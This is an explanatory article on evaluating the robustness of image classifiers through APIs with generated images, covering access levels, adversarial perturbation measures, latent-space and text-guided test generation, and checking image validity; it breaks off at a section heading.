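# Black-box robustness evaluation of image classifiers with generated images

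## What is measured, and what an API lets a tester see

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". Robustness evaluation measures how well a classifier's answers hold up when images change in ways that should not matter. Many companies offer their classifiers through an API, an interface that receives an image from a customer's software and sends back a reply. Someone testing a model through an API has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its gradients (explained below). One image sent and the reply to it make up one query.

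One way to test a classifier's robustness through an API is to generate images of a known class with a generative model, submit them to the classifier, and combine its outputs into a score. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) presents the best-known score of this kind. The meaning of such a score depends on how "robust" is defined and on how much of the classifier's output the API returns.

### From image to label

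To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns that list into one number per class, the logit. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts them into confidences, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its confidence. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox become confidences of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label is the class with the highest confidence, so this image is labelled cat.

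The confidences depend on the temperature, a number that the logits are divided by before they are converted to confidences. Dividing all three logits by 2 changes the confidences to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, but the label is still cat. A model's owner can change the temperature without changing any predicted class.

Not every service uses softmax. Some score each class separately, and then the confidences need not add up to 1.

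### Three levels of access

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them partly by what the API returns: the confidences of all classes, the confidences of the top few (top-k), or only the predicted label. APIs rarely return logits. According to *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), this is because logits reveal a lot about how the classes relate to each other, which makes the model easier for an outsider to copy.

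OpenAI's *Moderation* provides an example of a full reply. The service it describes flags harmful text and images, and returns a score for each of thirteen categories, six of which apply to images. In the sample reply for a frame from a war film, violence scores 0.86 and graphic violence 0.38. These two scores add up to more than 1 because a picture can belong to both categories at once.

Amazon's image-labelling service is closer to the top-few case. According to AWS's *DetectLabels*, it returns at most 1,000 labels, and only those with a confidence of at least 55% unless the caller sets another threshold. In the document's example, a picture of a tulip gets the labels "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each with a confidence of 99.0562%. All three are correct, but a tester who took "tulip" as the right answer and subtracted the score of its nearest rival would get zero. Testers therefore need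 to know how a service's labels relate before comparing their scores.

Google offers close to label-only access for some tasks. Google Cloud's *google.cloud.vision v1p1beta1.types.Likelihood* lists five verbal grades, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of a number, so that results stay stable when Google upgrades the model. OpenAI does return numbers, but it warns customers that rules built on its scores may need recalibrating over time as it upgrades its model. A robustness score computed from such numbers is therefore specific to the model version the tester queried.

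Sources disagree on how much commercial APIs usually return. Zhang and colleagues write that most return the whole set of probabilities. Suya and colleagues think deployed classifiers most likely return only the top few. They note that Google's labelling service draws on tens of thousands of labels, most of which would be useless to a customer, and that the vendor Clarifai returns scores for at most 200 classes. The documentation above fits Suya and colleagues' view better, and the APIs that return every probability seem to be those with few classes.

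The level of access limits what a tester can compute. For example, the confidence margin is the classifier's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other class. With all the confidences, the tester can always compute it. With the top two, the tester can compute it whenever the classifier is right. With only the top confidence, the tester can still find a minimum margin when the classifier is right, provided the confidences add up to 1. If the correct class gets 0.8, the other classes share the remaining 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.6. With only the label, the tester can't compute a margin and can only count right and wrong answers.

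Research on attacks has mostly overlooked the middle level, where the API returns top-k replies. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for it in their survey, and they built a second. They tested how well both could push images into a chosen wrong class, using up to 100,000 queries and only the top confidence. Their attack clearly beat the older one, but an attack that uses only the label mostly beat theirs, so nobody had yet found a good way to use the top confidence.

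The survey also sorts attacks by what data the attacker holds. A real API's training data is usually secret. Suya and colleagues found hardly any work on the case they consider most realistic, where the attacker has plenty of images but from a different source than the target's training images. A tester whose generator was trained on public photographs is in much the same position, and cannot directly check how closely those photographs resemble the API's training data.

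### How small a change is enough

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The minimal adversarial perturbation of an image is the smallest change to its pixels that changes the predicted class. The usual measure of size here is L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. The other common measure, L∞, is the largest change to any single value. Li and colleagues set the minimal perturbation to zero for an image that the classifier already gets wrong, since no alteration is necessary.

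Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack of a stated size. Ideally it would be the share that survives every possible change up to that size. Nobody can compute this ideal figure in general. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently) even for single-layer networks. Evaluators therefore look for upper and lower bounds on it.

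An attack searches for a change to an image that alters the predicted class. If it finds one of size 0.7, the minimal perturbation of that image is at most 0.7, though a better attack might find a smaller change. A certificate is a proof that no change up to some size, say 0.2, can alter the predicted class. That size is a certified lower bound on the minimal perturbation, which for this image lies between 0.2 and 0.7. A failed attack proves nothing about the image's minimal perturbation, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

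Average minimal perturbation and robust accuracy can also rank models differently. For example, one classifier might get half the images wrong from the start and need a change of 2 on each of the rest, while another needs a change of 0.6 on every image. The first has the higher average minimal perturbation (1 against 0.6, counting images it already gets wrong as 0), but at a budget of 0.5 its robust accuracy is 50% and the second's is 100%. Li and colleagues aim at the average, whereas the standard rankings use robust accuracy.

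### The standard test, and why it needs the model's insides

Those rankings are based on AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because many published defences had looked strong only against badly tuned attacks. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. In tests on more than 50 published models, all but two had a lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop was over 10%. An attack's strength also depends on its implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested one of AutoAttack's components in two programming libraries and scored how close each version came to the best known attack results. One version scored 90.9% and the other 26%.

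RobustBench is the public ranking of models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it allows either an L2 change of up to 0.5 or an L∞ change of up to 8/255. Both are small. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values would move each by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models across four of RobustBench's lists. The best model on the L∞ list for CIFAR-10 classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack.

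Three of AutoAttack's four components use gradients. Here, a gradient lists, for each colour value in the image, how much a small change to it would push the classifier towards a mistake. The attack moves all the values a little in the harmful direction, trims the total change to the permitted size, and repeats, 100 times in the standard setting. To compute the gradient, the software has to work backwards through every layer of the network, which requires the weights. An API returns only the network's final output, but a tester can estimate gradients by sending many slightly different images, or attack a substitute model and hope that the altered image also fools the real one. The fourth component, Square Attack, needs only queries, but Croce and Hein allow it 5,000 per image.

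An API can be attacked despite these obstacles. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) demonstrated attacks on Google's Cloud Vision API that made it assign images to a wrong class chosen by the attacker.

### Generators and latent codes

Testing with generated images uses new pictures instead of altering existing ones. The pictures come from a generator, which works like a machine with a hundred dials and a switch. The switch selects a class, such as "cat", and each setting of the dials produces one picture of a cat. Turning the dials a little may make the cat face the other way or sit on a different sofa, and setting them all at random produces a cat that no one has photographed. One complete setting of the dials is called a latent code, and all possible settings together make up the latent space.

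The latent code $z$ is a vector of random numbers, which Li and colleagues draw from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero. They write the generator as $G$ and the resulting image as $G(z)$. The tester can generate an unlimited number of images and knows which class each one was meant to show.

### Two different questions

"Robustness" refers to two measures that are easy to confuse: how small a pixel change can fool the classifier, and how often the classifier fails on varied but ordinary images of a class.

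A classifier that has learned to recognise swans by the water around them might label every swan on a lake correctly, whatever tiny changes are made to the pixels, and still fail on swans in a field. Another classifier might recognise swans anywhere, yet for each picture there could be an invisible change that makes it label the swan a toaster. Knowing how well either classifier handles pixel changes would not help much in predicting how well it handles swans in fields.

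RobustBench ranks models on adversarial attacks and has separate lists for common corruptions such as noise and blur, which report average rather than worst-case accuracy. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) observe in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that researchers often discuss the two kinds of robustness separately, although improving one can worsen the other. Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples, can make the model rely more on misleading cues such as the background. They also found cases where adversarial changes to the training data reduced that reliance. Their experiments used synthetic data built to match their theory, so it is still unclear how common such cases are in real classifiers.

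There is better evidence that robust models are less accurate on unaltered test images. Bunzel compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the list. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that training against natural variation learned with generative models gave up to 20 to 30 points more accuracy in difficult natural conditions than adversarially robust classifiers had. The best model for a buyer might therefore depend on whether they are more worried about natural conditions such as fog or about deliberate attacks.

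Generated images most directly test how a classifier handles ordinary images. A tester can send it a thousand generated cats and count the mistakes. GREAT Score uses the same kind of images to assess robustness to pixel changes, without changing any pixels. This inference is much less direct and depends on a theorem connecting confidence margins to minimal perturbations.

### The procedure in four steps

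Suppose an API knows only two classes, cat and dog, and returns a confidence for each.

1. Generate. The tester sets the class to "cat", draws a random latent code, and the generator produces a picture.
2. Check. Someone looks at the picture to see whether it is a recognisable animal at all, and whether that animal is a cat.
3. Query. The tester sends the picture to the API, which replies 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog.
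4. Aggregate. The answer is correct, with a confidence margin of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The tester repeats the first three steps for many pictures and combines the results, either into an error rate or into an average based on the margins, as in GREAT Score.

If the API had returned only the word "cat", the tester could count this picture as one correct answer but would have no margin to average. If the confidences had been swapped, the margin would be −0.8. That counts as an error in the first kind of summary and as zero in GREAT Score.

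Li and colleagues' algorithm for GREAT Score queries the classifier without first checking that the generated image shows the intended class. If the generator was set to "cat" but produced a dog, a classifier that gives "cat" a score of 0.9 is confidently wrong. A tester who skipped the check would record that as a success with a margin of 0.8, and would give a zero to a classifier that correctly answered "dog".

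## Generating the test images

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched the latent space for images that the classifier got wrong, rather than drawing latent codes at random. They wanted to find mistakes that could plausibly occur in practice, so they looked for images that resembled real handwriting or photographs instead of adding faint noise that no pen or camera would produce. The search needed only black-box access to the classifier.

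They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks that train against each other. A critic learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to make images that the critic takes for real. They also trained an inverter, a network that works backwards from an image to a latent code. For a test image $x$ the inverter gives a code $E(x)$, and the search looks for the nearest code whose image gets a different label from the classifier $f$:

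$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \lVert z - E(x) \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x)$$

The distance from $E(x)$ to $z^*$ is the latent distance. It plays the same part here as the minimal adversarial perturbation does for pixels.

The simplest version of the search works outwards in thin shells. It draws 5,000 random codes at a distance of up to 0.01 from $E(x)$, turns each into an image and queries the classifier. If every image keeps the original label, it moves out to distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and continues in steps of 0.01. Once some images in a shell get a different label, it returns the one whose code is closest to $E(x)$. Finding a mistake at a distance of 1 takes about half a million queries. A second version starts with a wide range and narrows it each time it finds a closer mistake, which made it about four times as fast. Both versions need only the predicted label.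 Zhao and colleagues ran the same kind of search with sentences against the live Google Translate API in October 2017.

They then used latent distance to compare classifiers, including a random forest and LeNet, a small neural network. A random forest combines decision trees and has no gradients, so gradient attacks don't work on it. On 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the average distance was 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet. LeNet needed the larger change on 78% of the images. It was also more accurate on ordinary test images (98.71% against 90.45%). Across 80 further neural networks, average latent distance rose with test accuracy. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the method could help evaluate black-box classifiers even when nobody had labelled the test images.

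The method's weakness is that the search stops when the predicted label changes, whether or not the picture still shows the same thing. To make a classifier label a church as a tower, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case turned a tree into a tower. A classifier that labels that last picture "tower" is arguably right. The problem gets worse as classifiers get better, because the search has to alter the picture more to change the label. In a small pilot study, people thought 88% of the images that fooled the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those that fooled LeNet. With a perfect classifier, the search could return only pictures that had really changed class.

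Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the classifiers concerned still need much larger changes than others do. That seems a fair defence of the ranking, but it doesn't help a tester who wants to count mistakes, since someone still has to look at the images.

Searching is one of four common ways to make test images:

| Way of making images | What goes in | What comes out | Needs the classifier's gradients? | How it typically fails |
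|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A class label and a random latent code | A new image | No | The image doesn't show the class |
| Latent noise | An existing image and random noise | A variant of that image | No | The generator reproduces the image badly, or the noise rarely leads to mistakes |
| Editing attributes or text | An image or a prompt, and a named change | An image with that change | No | The edit changes other things too, sometimes the class |
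| Searching | A starting image or code, and the classifier's replies or gradients | An image the classifier gets wrong | Depends on the search | The image really belongs to another class |

### Sampling new images

Sampling is the simplest of these and the one GREAT Score uses. A sampled image does not always show the intended class. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) generated images with BigGAN, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept only the images that a classifier put in the intended class, and asked five people to vote on what each one showed. In a typical run, the majority rejected about 53 of 192 images, or 28%.

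Generated images can also be harder or easier than photographs, even when they show the right class. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) generated pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. With the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the class name, ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got 68% of the pictures right. Replacing the class name with a text code fitted to ImageNet's own photographs of that class raised accuracy to 74%. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the six-point difference came entirely from the change in prompt.

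*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where generated images were easier to classify than photographs. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption and can classify images by comparing them with class names, classified 74.64% of ImageNet photographs correctly. It classified 94 to 96% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of objects with varied backgrounds, textures and materials correctly. This may be partly because Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with a text encoder from the CLIP family, so the two models associate similar images with a word like "backpack". Accuracy on generated images is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy on photographs. It is safer to use it to compare classifiers on the same images, although a classifier related to the generator might still have an advantage.

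### Measuring robustness in the latent space

In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) grouped sampling, latent noise and search into one family of measurements. They trained a separate generative model for each class. For class $i$, the generator $G_i$ turns latent codes into images, and the encoder $E_i$, like Zhao and colleagues' inverter, turns images into latent codes.

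Latent generation accuracy (LGA) is the share of newly generated images that the classifier gets right. Latent reconstruction accuracy (LRA) starts from a real image $x$ of class $i$, encodes it, generates it again and checks the answer for the copy:

$$\text{LGA} = P\big(f(G_i(z)) = i\big) \qquad\qquad \text{LRA} = P\big(f(G_i(E_i(x))) = i\big)$$

In LGA, $z$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. Comparing LRA with accuracy on the original photographs shows how much the generator loses in copying them. If a classifier got 97% of the photographs right but only 90% of the copies, a tester should suspect the copies before the classifier.

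The next measure adds noise to the latent code:

$$z' = \frac{z + \epsilon\,\delta}{\sqrt{1 + \epsilon^2}}$$

Here $\delta$ is a fresh random vector from the same distribution as $z$, and $\epsilon$ sets the amount of noise. The division keeps the variance of each entry at 1, as it was when the generator was trained. Without it, the variance would rise to $1 + \epsilon^2$, and the generator might produce poor images. At $\epsilon = 0$ the image doesn't change, at $\epsilon = 1$ the original code and the noise count equally, and for very large $\epsilon$ the result is a random new image of the class.

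Local latent noise accuracy (LLNA) is the share of noisy versions of one image that the classifier gets right:

$$\text{LLNA}(x, i, \epsilon) = P\big(f(G_i(z')) = i\big), \qquad z = E_i(x)$$

For one face photograph with $\epsilon = 0.5$, an ordinarily trained network classified 82.5% of the noisy versions correctly, and a network trained on noisy images classified 92% correctly. But random noise was a very inefficient way to find mistakes. Buzhinsky and colleagues suggest reading LLNA as a measure of how stable a prediction is.

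Their last group of measures looks for the smallest latent change that causes a mistake. They define it through likelihood, asking for the most likely noise that changes the answer. Under normally distributed noise, smaller changes are always more likely, so this comes down to a distance:

$$\rho(z, i) = \min_{\Delta} \left\{ \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}} \;:\; f\!\left(G_i\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}} + \Delta\right)\right) \neq i \right\}$$

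The code has $n$ entries, and dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ puts codes of different lengths on the same scale. The search starts from a slightly shrunken code, which usually gives a more typical picture of the class.

The tester can compute four measures for a whole classifier from $\rho$. The average $\rho$ is the latent adversarial generation severity (LAGS) if the tester starts from generated images, and the latent adversarial reconstruction severity (LARS) if the tester starts from real ones. The share of images for which $\rho$ exceeds a chosen threshold gives the corresponding accuracies, LAGA and LARA. The severities correspond to average minimal perturbation in pixel space, and the accuracies to robust accuracy.

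To find the smallest change, Buzhinsky and colleagues reduce the classifier's margin for the correct class step by step until it turns negative. Each step uses gradients passed back through the classifier and then the generator, so the search doesn't work through an API. (The paper's related-work section calls this search black-box and Zhao and colleagues' search white-box, but the labels are swapped.) A tester with only an API can still measure LGA, LRA and LLNA, because these need only predicted labels. To find the worst case, the tester would need a search that uses only queries to the classifier.

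### Latent robustness followed accuracy

Buzhinsky and colleagues tried these measures on three tasks: MNIST digits, telling men from women in celebrity photographs (CelebA), and telling bedrooms from churches (LSUN). For each task they trained five small networks. Two of the five learned from images with heavy visible noise, which made them much harder to fool with pixel changes. The results for CelebA were:

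| Network | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on generated images (LGA) | Average smallest pixel change | Average smallest latent change (LARS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for one round only | 95.0% | 95.9% | 0.0037 | 0.0801 |
| Ordinary training | 97.5% | 98.2% | 0.0041 | 0.0972 |
| Ordinary training with data augmentation | 96.5% | 97.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0914 |
| Trained on noisy images | 96.8% | 97.1% | 0.0143 | 0.0957 |
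| Noisy images and data augmentation | 94.7% | 94.9% | 0.0135 | 0.0828 |

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images. Pixel changes here are L2 distances scaled by image size, and latent changes are for $\epsilon = 0.5$.

Training on noisy images more than tripled the pixel change needed to fool the network, from 0.0041 to 0.0143, but slightly reduced the latent change needed. The order of the networks by latent change matches their order by accuracy on photographs, except that the bottom two swap places. The same is true on LSUN. Latent robustness therefore followed ordinary accuracy rather than conventional adversarial robustness.

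The noise-trained networks' pixel robustness showed only in the generated images. The smallest latent changes that fooled these networks altered the images more, even though they were no larger in latent distance than those that fooled the other networks.

MNIST was an exception, since latent and pixel robustness rose together there. But the latent changes were so large that they produced codes unlike any the generator had learned from, which makes those results harder to interpret.

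Buzhinsky and colleagues tentatively suggest that accuracy and latent robustness go together because both measure how a classifier handles natural images, random ones for accuracy and the most difficult nearby ones for latent robustness. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that latent distance rises with accuracy. The evidence is limited, because each task used only five small networks and the tasks that show the pattern have only two classes. The search can also miss the smallest change and so overstate robustness. About half of the smallest changes found on CelebA at $\epsilon = 0.5$ produced visible flaws, so some of the apparent mistakes may be due to flawed images.

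If the pattern holds more widely, a tester can't assume that a classifier which does well on generated images will also resist pixel attacks.

Buzhinsky and colleagues also found that newly generated images needed smaller latent changes than copies of real photographs did, with averages of 0.0685 and 0.0972 for the ordinary CelebA network. They attribute this to the lower quality of the generated images, which made the classifiers less confident from the start. If that's right, a weak generator could lower any score that uses confidence margins, even when the classifier is no less robust.

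### Changing the generator from inside

Two other methods go further than the latent code and change what happens inside the generator. Both need the classifier's gradients.

A generator builds an image layer by layer. Early layers determine broad features, such as the shape of a building, and late layers determine details, such as the texture of its bricks. Dunn and colleagues added small changes to the outputs of chosen layers of BigGAN, which let them test coarse and fine changes separately. For each image, they picked a wrong class at random and used gradients to find a change that made the classifier predict that class. They started with a tight limit on the size of the change and relaxed it until the search succeeded, which took about a minute per image on one graphics processor. In one case, the classifier classified a volcano as a goldfish after the search darkened the sky and added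 erupting lava and some rocks in the foreground.

The average change needed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 was 7.4 in the generator's last six layers (fine changes) and 89 in its first six (coarse changes). For a ResNet-50 trained to resist L2 pixel attacks, the averages were 141 and 33. Adversarial training had made the network about 19 times harder to fool with fine changes but much easier to fool with coarse ones. A second adversarially trained network showed the same pattern.

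Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine texture, so it depends more on coarse features, some of which are also unreliable. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that pixel robustness didn't help against latent changes on CelebA and LSUN, while Dunn and colleagues found that it could do harm. On MNIST, though, Dunn and colleagues found that adversarial training neither helped nor harmed robustness to coarse changes.

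Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, changed the generator's weights. Adversarial Pivotal Tuning (APT) starts from a real photograph and works in two stages:

1. It finds the latent code with which the generator, StyleGAN-XL, best reproduces the photograph. It then keeps this code fixed.
2. It adjusts the generator's weights so that the picture stays close to the photograph, looks real to the network that StyleGAN-XL trained against, and gets a wrong label from the classifier. It stops when the picture has moved a set distance from the photograph.

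This takes around five minutes. The resulting changes are often small but visible, such as a mantis missing an eye or an airship without lettering.

APT lowered the accuracy of PRIME-ResNet50, a classifier trained for robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur, from 77.1% to 57.7% on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. It is a much weaker attack than a standard pixel attack, which lowered accuracy to 2.4%, but its images look natural and mostly keep their class. People assigned the original class to 90% of APT's images and 95% of the real photographs, compared with 12.5% of images from an earlier method that used the same generator but changed only the latent code. This suggests that Zhao and colleagues' latent search, which worked for ten digits, may not keep the class on photographs in 1,000 classes.

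A tester can't run APT or Dunn and colleagues' method directly on an API. However, APT's images also caused mistakes in classifiers it had never used. Images made against PRIME-ResNet50 lowered the accuracy of MAE-ViT-H, a much stronger network, from 87.0% to 73.8%. A tester could therefore make the images against an open model and send them to the API, using one query per image. But if the API classified them correctly, that might only mean that its weaknesses differ from the open model's.

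### Editing images with text

Latent changes aren't labeled, so a tester who finds that a classifier fails at a latent distance of 0.09 still doesn't know whether the lighting, the background or the shape of the object caused the failure. Text-guided methods start from a change described in words, and they need only the classifier's outputs.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automated the whole process. One model writes a caption for a test photograph. A language model then changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the type of picture (a photograph might become a painting). A filter removes edits that change the class itself. Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption while keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible. Finally, the tester compares the classifier's answers on the original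 and edited images.

Prabhu and colleagues used a generator to edit photographs from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers tend to rely on context. On the edited images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.86% to 74.01%, and three other models lost between 4.2 and 8.0 points. Changing the background affected the models' confidence most. In a photograph of huskies pulling a dog sled, ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled once the huskies were changed to schnauzers. As a control, they also ran the photographs through the generator without any edit, and accuracy hardly changed, so regenerating the images did not cause the drop.

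Part of ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop in accuracy may have come from edits that made the label wrong. In a study with 15 people and 50 edited images, the original label still fitted 95% of the images. One edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar", so the label no longer fitted. If 5% of all the edited images had lost their class, and ResNet-50 would have got about 80% of those right before the edit, this alone could lower its measured accuracy by up to 4 points. Such failures aren't negligible compared with drops of this size, although Prabhu and colleagues consider them too rare to matter much.

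ImageNet-D produces far larger drops in accuracy because of how Zhang, Pan and colleagues chose the images. They combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials in prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". CLIP classified most of the resulting pictures correctly, so they kept only those that four known models, three of them versions of CLIP, got wrong. People then checked that each picture was valid. ResNet-101's accuracy was 12.64% on the final 4,835 images, compared with 67.66% on ImageNet.

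This is also a kind of search, but it needs neither gradients nor queries to the classifier under test. It relies on different models making similar mistakes, and evidently they often do. The low accuracy doesn't show how often ResNet-101 would fail on backpacks in wheat fields, since Zhang, Pan and colleagues had removed most of the easy pictures. Selecting for failure also raises the share of pictures that the generator drew wrongly. If a prompt asks for a ladle and the generator draws a spoon, all four models may "fail" on it, and the picture stays in the set until a person removes it. The human check therefore matters more here than for a random sample.

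Both LANCE and ImageNet-D treat a change as either present or absent. Dünkel and colleagues made it gradual. For each class and each kind of change, such as snow, they trained a small set of extra weights for Stable Diffusion that works like a slider:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{snow}}$$

The original weights are $\theta$, and $s$ controls the amount of snow. The slider stays off during the early steps of generation, when the model determines the layout, so that the object keeps its shape while the snow builds up. The failure point is the lowest $s$ at which the classifier gives a wrong answer. It resembles a minimal adversarial perturbation, but it measures a change that is meaningful to people, and a tester can find it with a handful of queries.

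CNS-Bench covers 14 styles and weather conditions at five levels of severity, and Dünkel and colleagues used it to test more than 40 classifiers. The rankings varied with both the type of change and its severity. The best classifier in light snow may not be the best in heavy snow, and a benchmark with only one level of snow would not show this.

Setting the slider too high can also hide the object. The usual remedy is to have CLIP discard pictures that no longer match the class name. On images that people had labelled, this caught 90% of the pictures that no longer showed their class, but it also discarded 36% of the good ones. Many of these were hard to classify, so discarding them made classifiers look more robust than they were. Dünkel and colleagues added a comparison between each edited picture and its unedited version. Their filter caught 88% of the bad pictures and discarded only 12%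 of the good ones.

Work in 2026 uses newer generators and tests more kinds of model. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by changing one concept at a time with the image editors FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. It also checks automatically for a problem that LANCE had with backgrounds, where the edit sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture. Software marks the region that should change, and an edit passes only if it changes enough inside that region and little outside it. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) covers object detection as well as classification and uses a separate diffusion model for each task, including one adapted to road scenes.

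### An agent that chooses what to test

In all of these methods, people decide in advance what kinds of change to try. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) left that choice to a language model. Their agent, SAIA, receives a classifier and a concept such as "teacher", and tries to identify the image features the classifier relies on to recognise that concept.

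SAIA can write prompts for an image generator, edit images, query the classifier and read its scores. For example, it might test whether the classifier responds to classrooms by generating teachers in classrooms and teachers outdoors, then comparing the scores. To test a conclusion, it has a separate language model write one set of prompts that should give high scores if the conclusion is right, and another that should give low scores. If the two groups of images don't get clearly different scores, SAIA revises its conclusion and starts again. It may do this up to ten times, but usually stops after two to four. SAIA doesn't need gradients, but it does need scores, so an API that returns only labels wouldn't be enough.

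Nobody knows for certain what a real classifier relies on, so Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built 130 test models whose reliances were known. One detects birds but gives a lower score when there is no beach in the picture. SAIA's descriptions predicted the behaviour of these models better than those of an otherwise similar agent that didn't check its conclusions. When the reliance was strong, a language model acting as judge rated SAIA's description closer to the truth than a rival method's about 60% of the time, a modest lead over the 50% expected from guessing.

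Models that depended on two features were harder. On five that required both at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both features 80% of the time, and the agent without self-checking never did. On five where either feature was enough, SAIA found both only 20% of the time, probably because it stopped looking after finding the first.

On real models, SAIA found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and scientists by traditional laboratories. It also found that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A buyer could act on the last finding more easily than on a single robustness score, because they would know to look for failures where people cross without a crosswalk.

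SAIA's findings depend on the quality of the generated images. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues note that SAIA is less reliable for rare concepts, which image generators draw badly, and that the language model's prior assumptions can bias what SAIA tests. SAIA did worse on test models with unusual biases, such as an apron detector that responded more to aprons on men. The researchers find that self-checking reduces tool errors, but the check also uses generated images. If a generator blurs the face of every teacher it draws outdoors, SAIA could conclude that the classifier relies on a classroom setting when it actually relies on a clear face, and more images from the same generator would seem to confirm this.

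## Checking that the images still show the labelled class

Suppose a tester uses a generator to make an image of a handwritten 5, and the classifier labels it "1". This should count as a classifier error only if the image shows a 5, not a 1 or an unreadable squiggle.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's task. A picture of a car is invalid for a classifier of animals, though the classifier will still assign it an animal label because those are its only labels. A valid image doesn't have to be realistic, since people can recognise a dog in a crude edit. It also doesn't have to show the intended class, so the 1 in the example is a valid digit even though it has not preserved its label.

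### How bad images distort an error rate

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 generated images to a classifier, and 100 of them are invalid or no longer show the labelled class. The classifier gets 5% of the other 900 wrong, or 45 images. It also gives 90 of the 100 bad images a label other than the intended one, and the tester records these as errors too. The measured error rate is 13.5%, although the true rate is 5%, and two thirds of the recorded errors are due to the generator.

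In general, let $q$ be the share of bad images, $e$ the true error rate on good images, and $r$ the share of bad images that the tester records as errors. The measured error rate $m$ is then

$$m = (1-q)\,e + q\,r \qquad \text{and so} \qquad e = \frac{m - q\,r}{1-q}$$

In the example, $m = 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.135$.

Bad images also make the differences between classifiers look smaller. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 9.9% on the same images. The other classifier makes five times as many mistakes, but its measured rate is only about a third higher. A perfect classifier would have a measured rate no lower than 10%, because it would label every bad image by what it really shows and be marked wrong.

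Checking a random subsample by hand corrects the figure. Someone looks at, say, 200 of the images without knowing how the classifier answered. They should reject about 20, and the classifier should have got about 9 of the other 180 wrong, which again gives 5%. This estimate is rough, since chance alone could easily have produced 5 errors or 13.

Checking failures and successes separately is more efficient. Checking all 135 recorded failures would show that 45 are real errors. The 865 recorded successes include 10 bad images, so a random 100 of them would contain about one, which is enough to show that few successes need removing. The corrected error rate is 45 out of 900 good images (45 failures and 855 successes), or 5%. If there are too many failures to check, a random sample will do. If a third of the sample are real errors, about a third of all the recorded failures probably are too.

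### Searching for failures makes the problem worse

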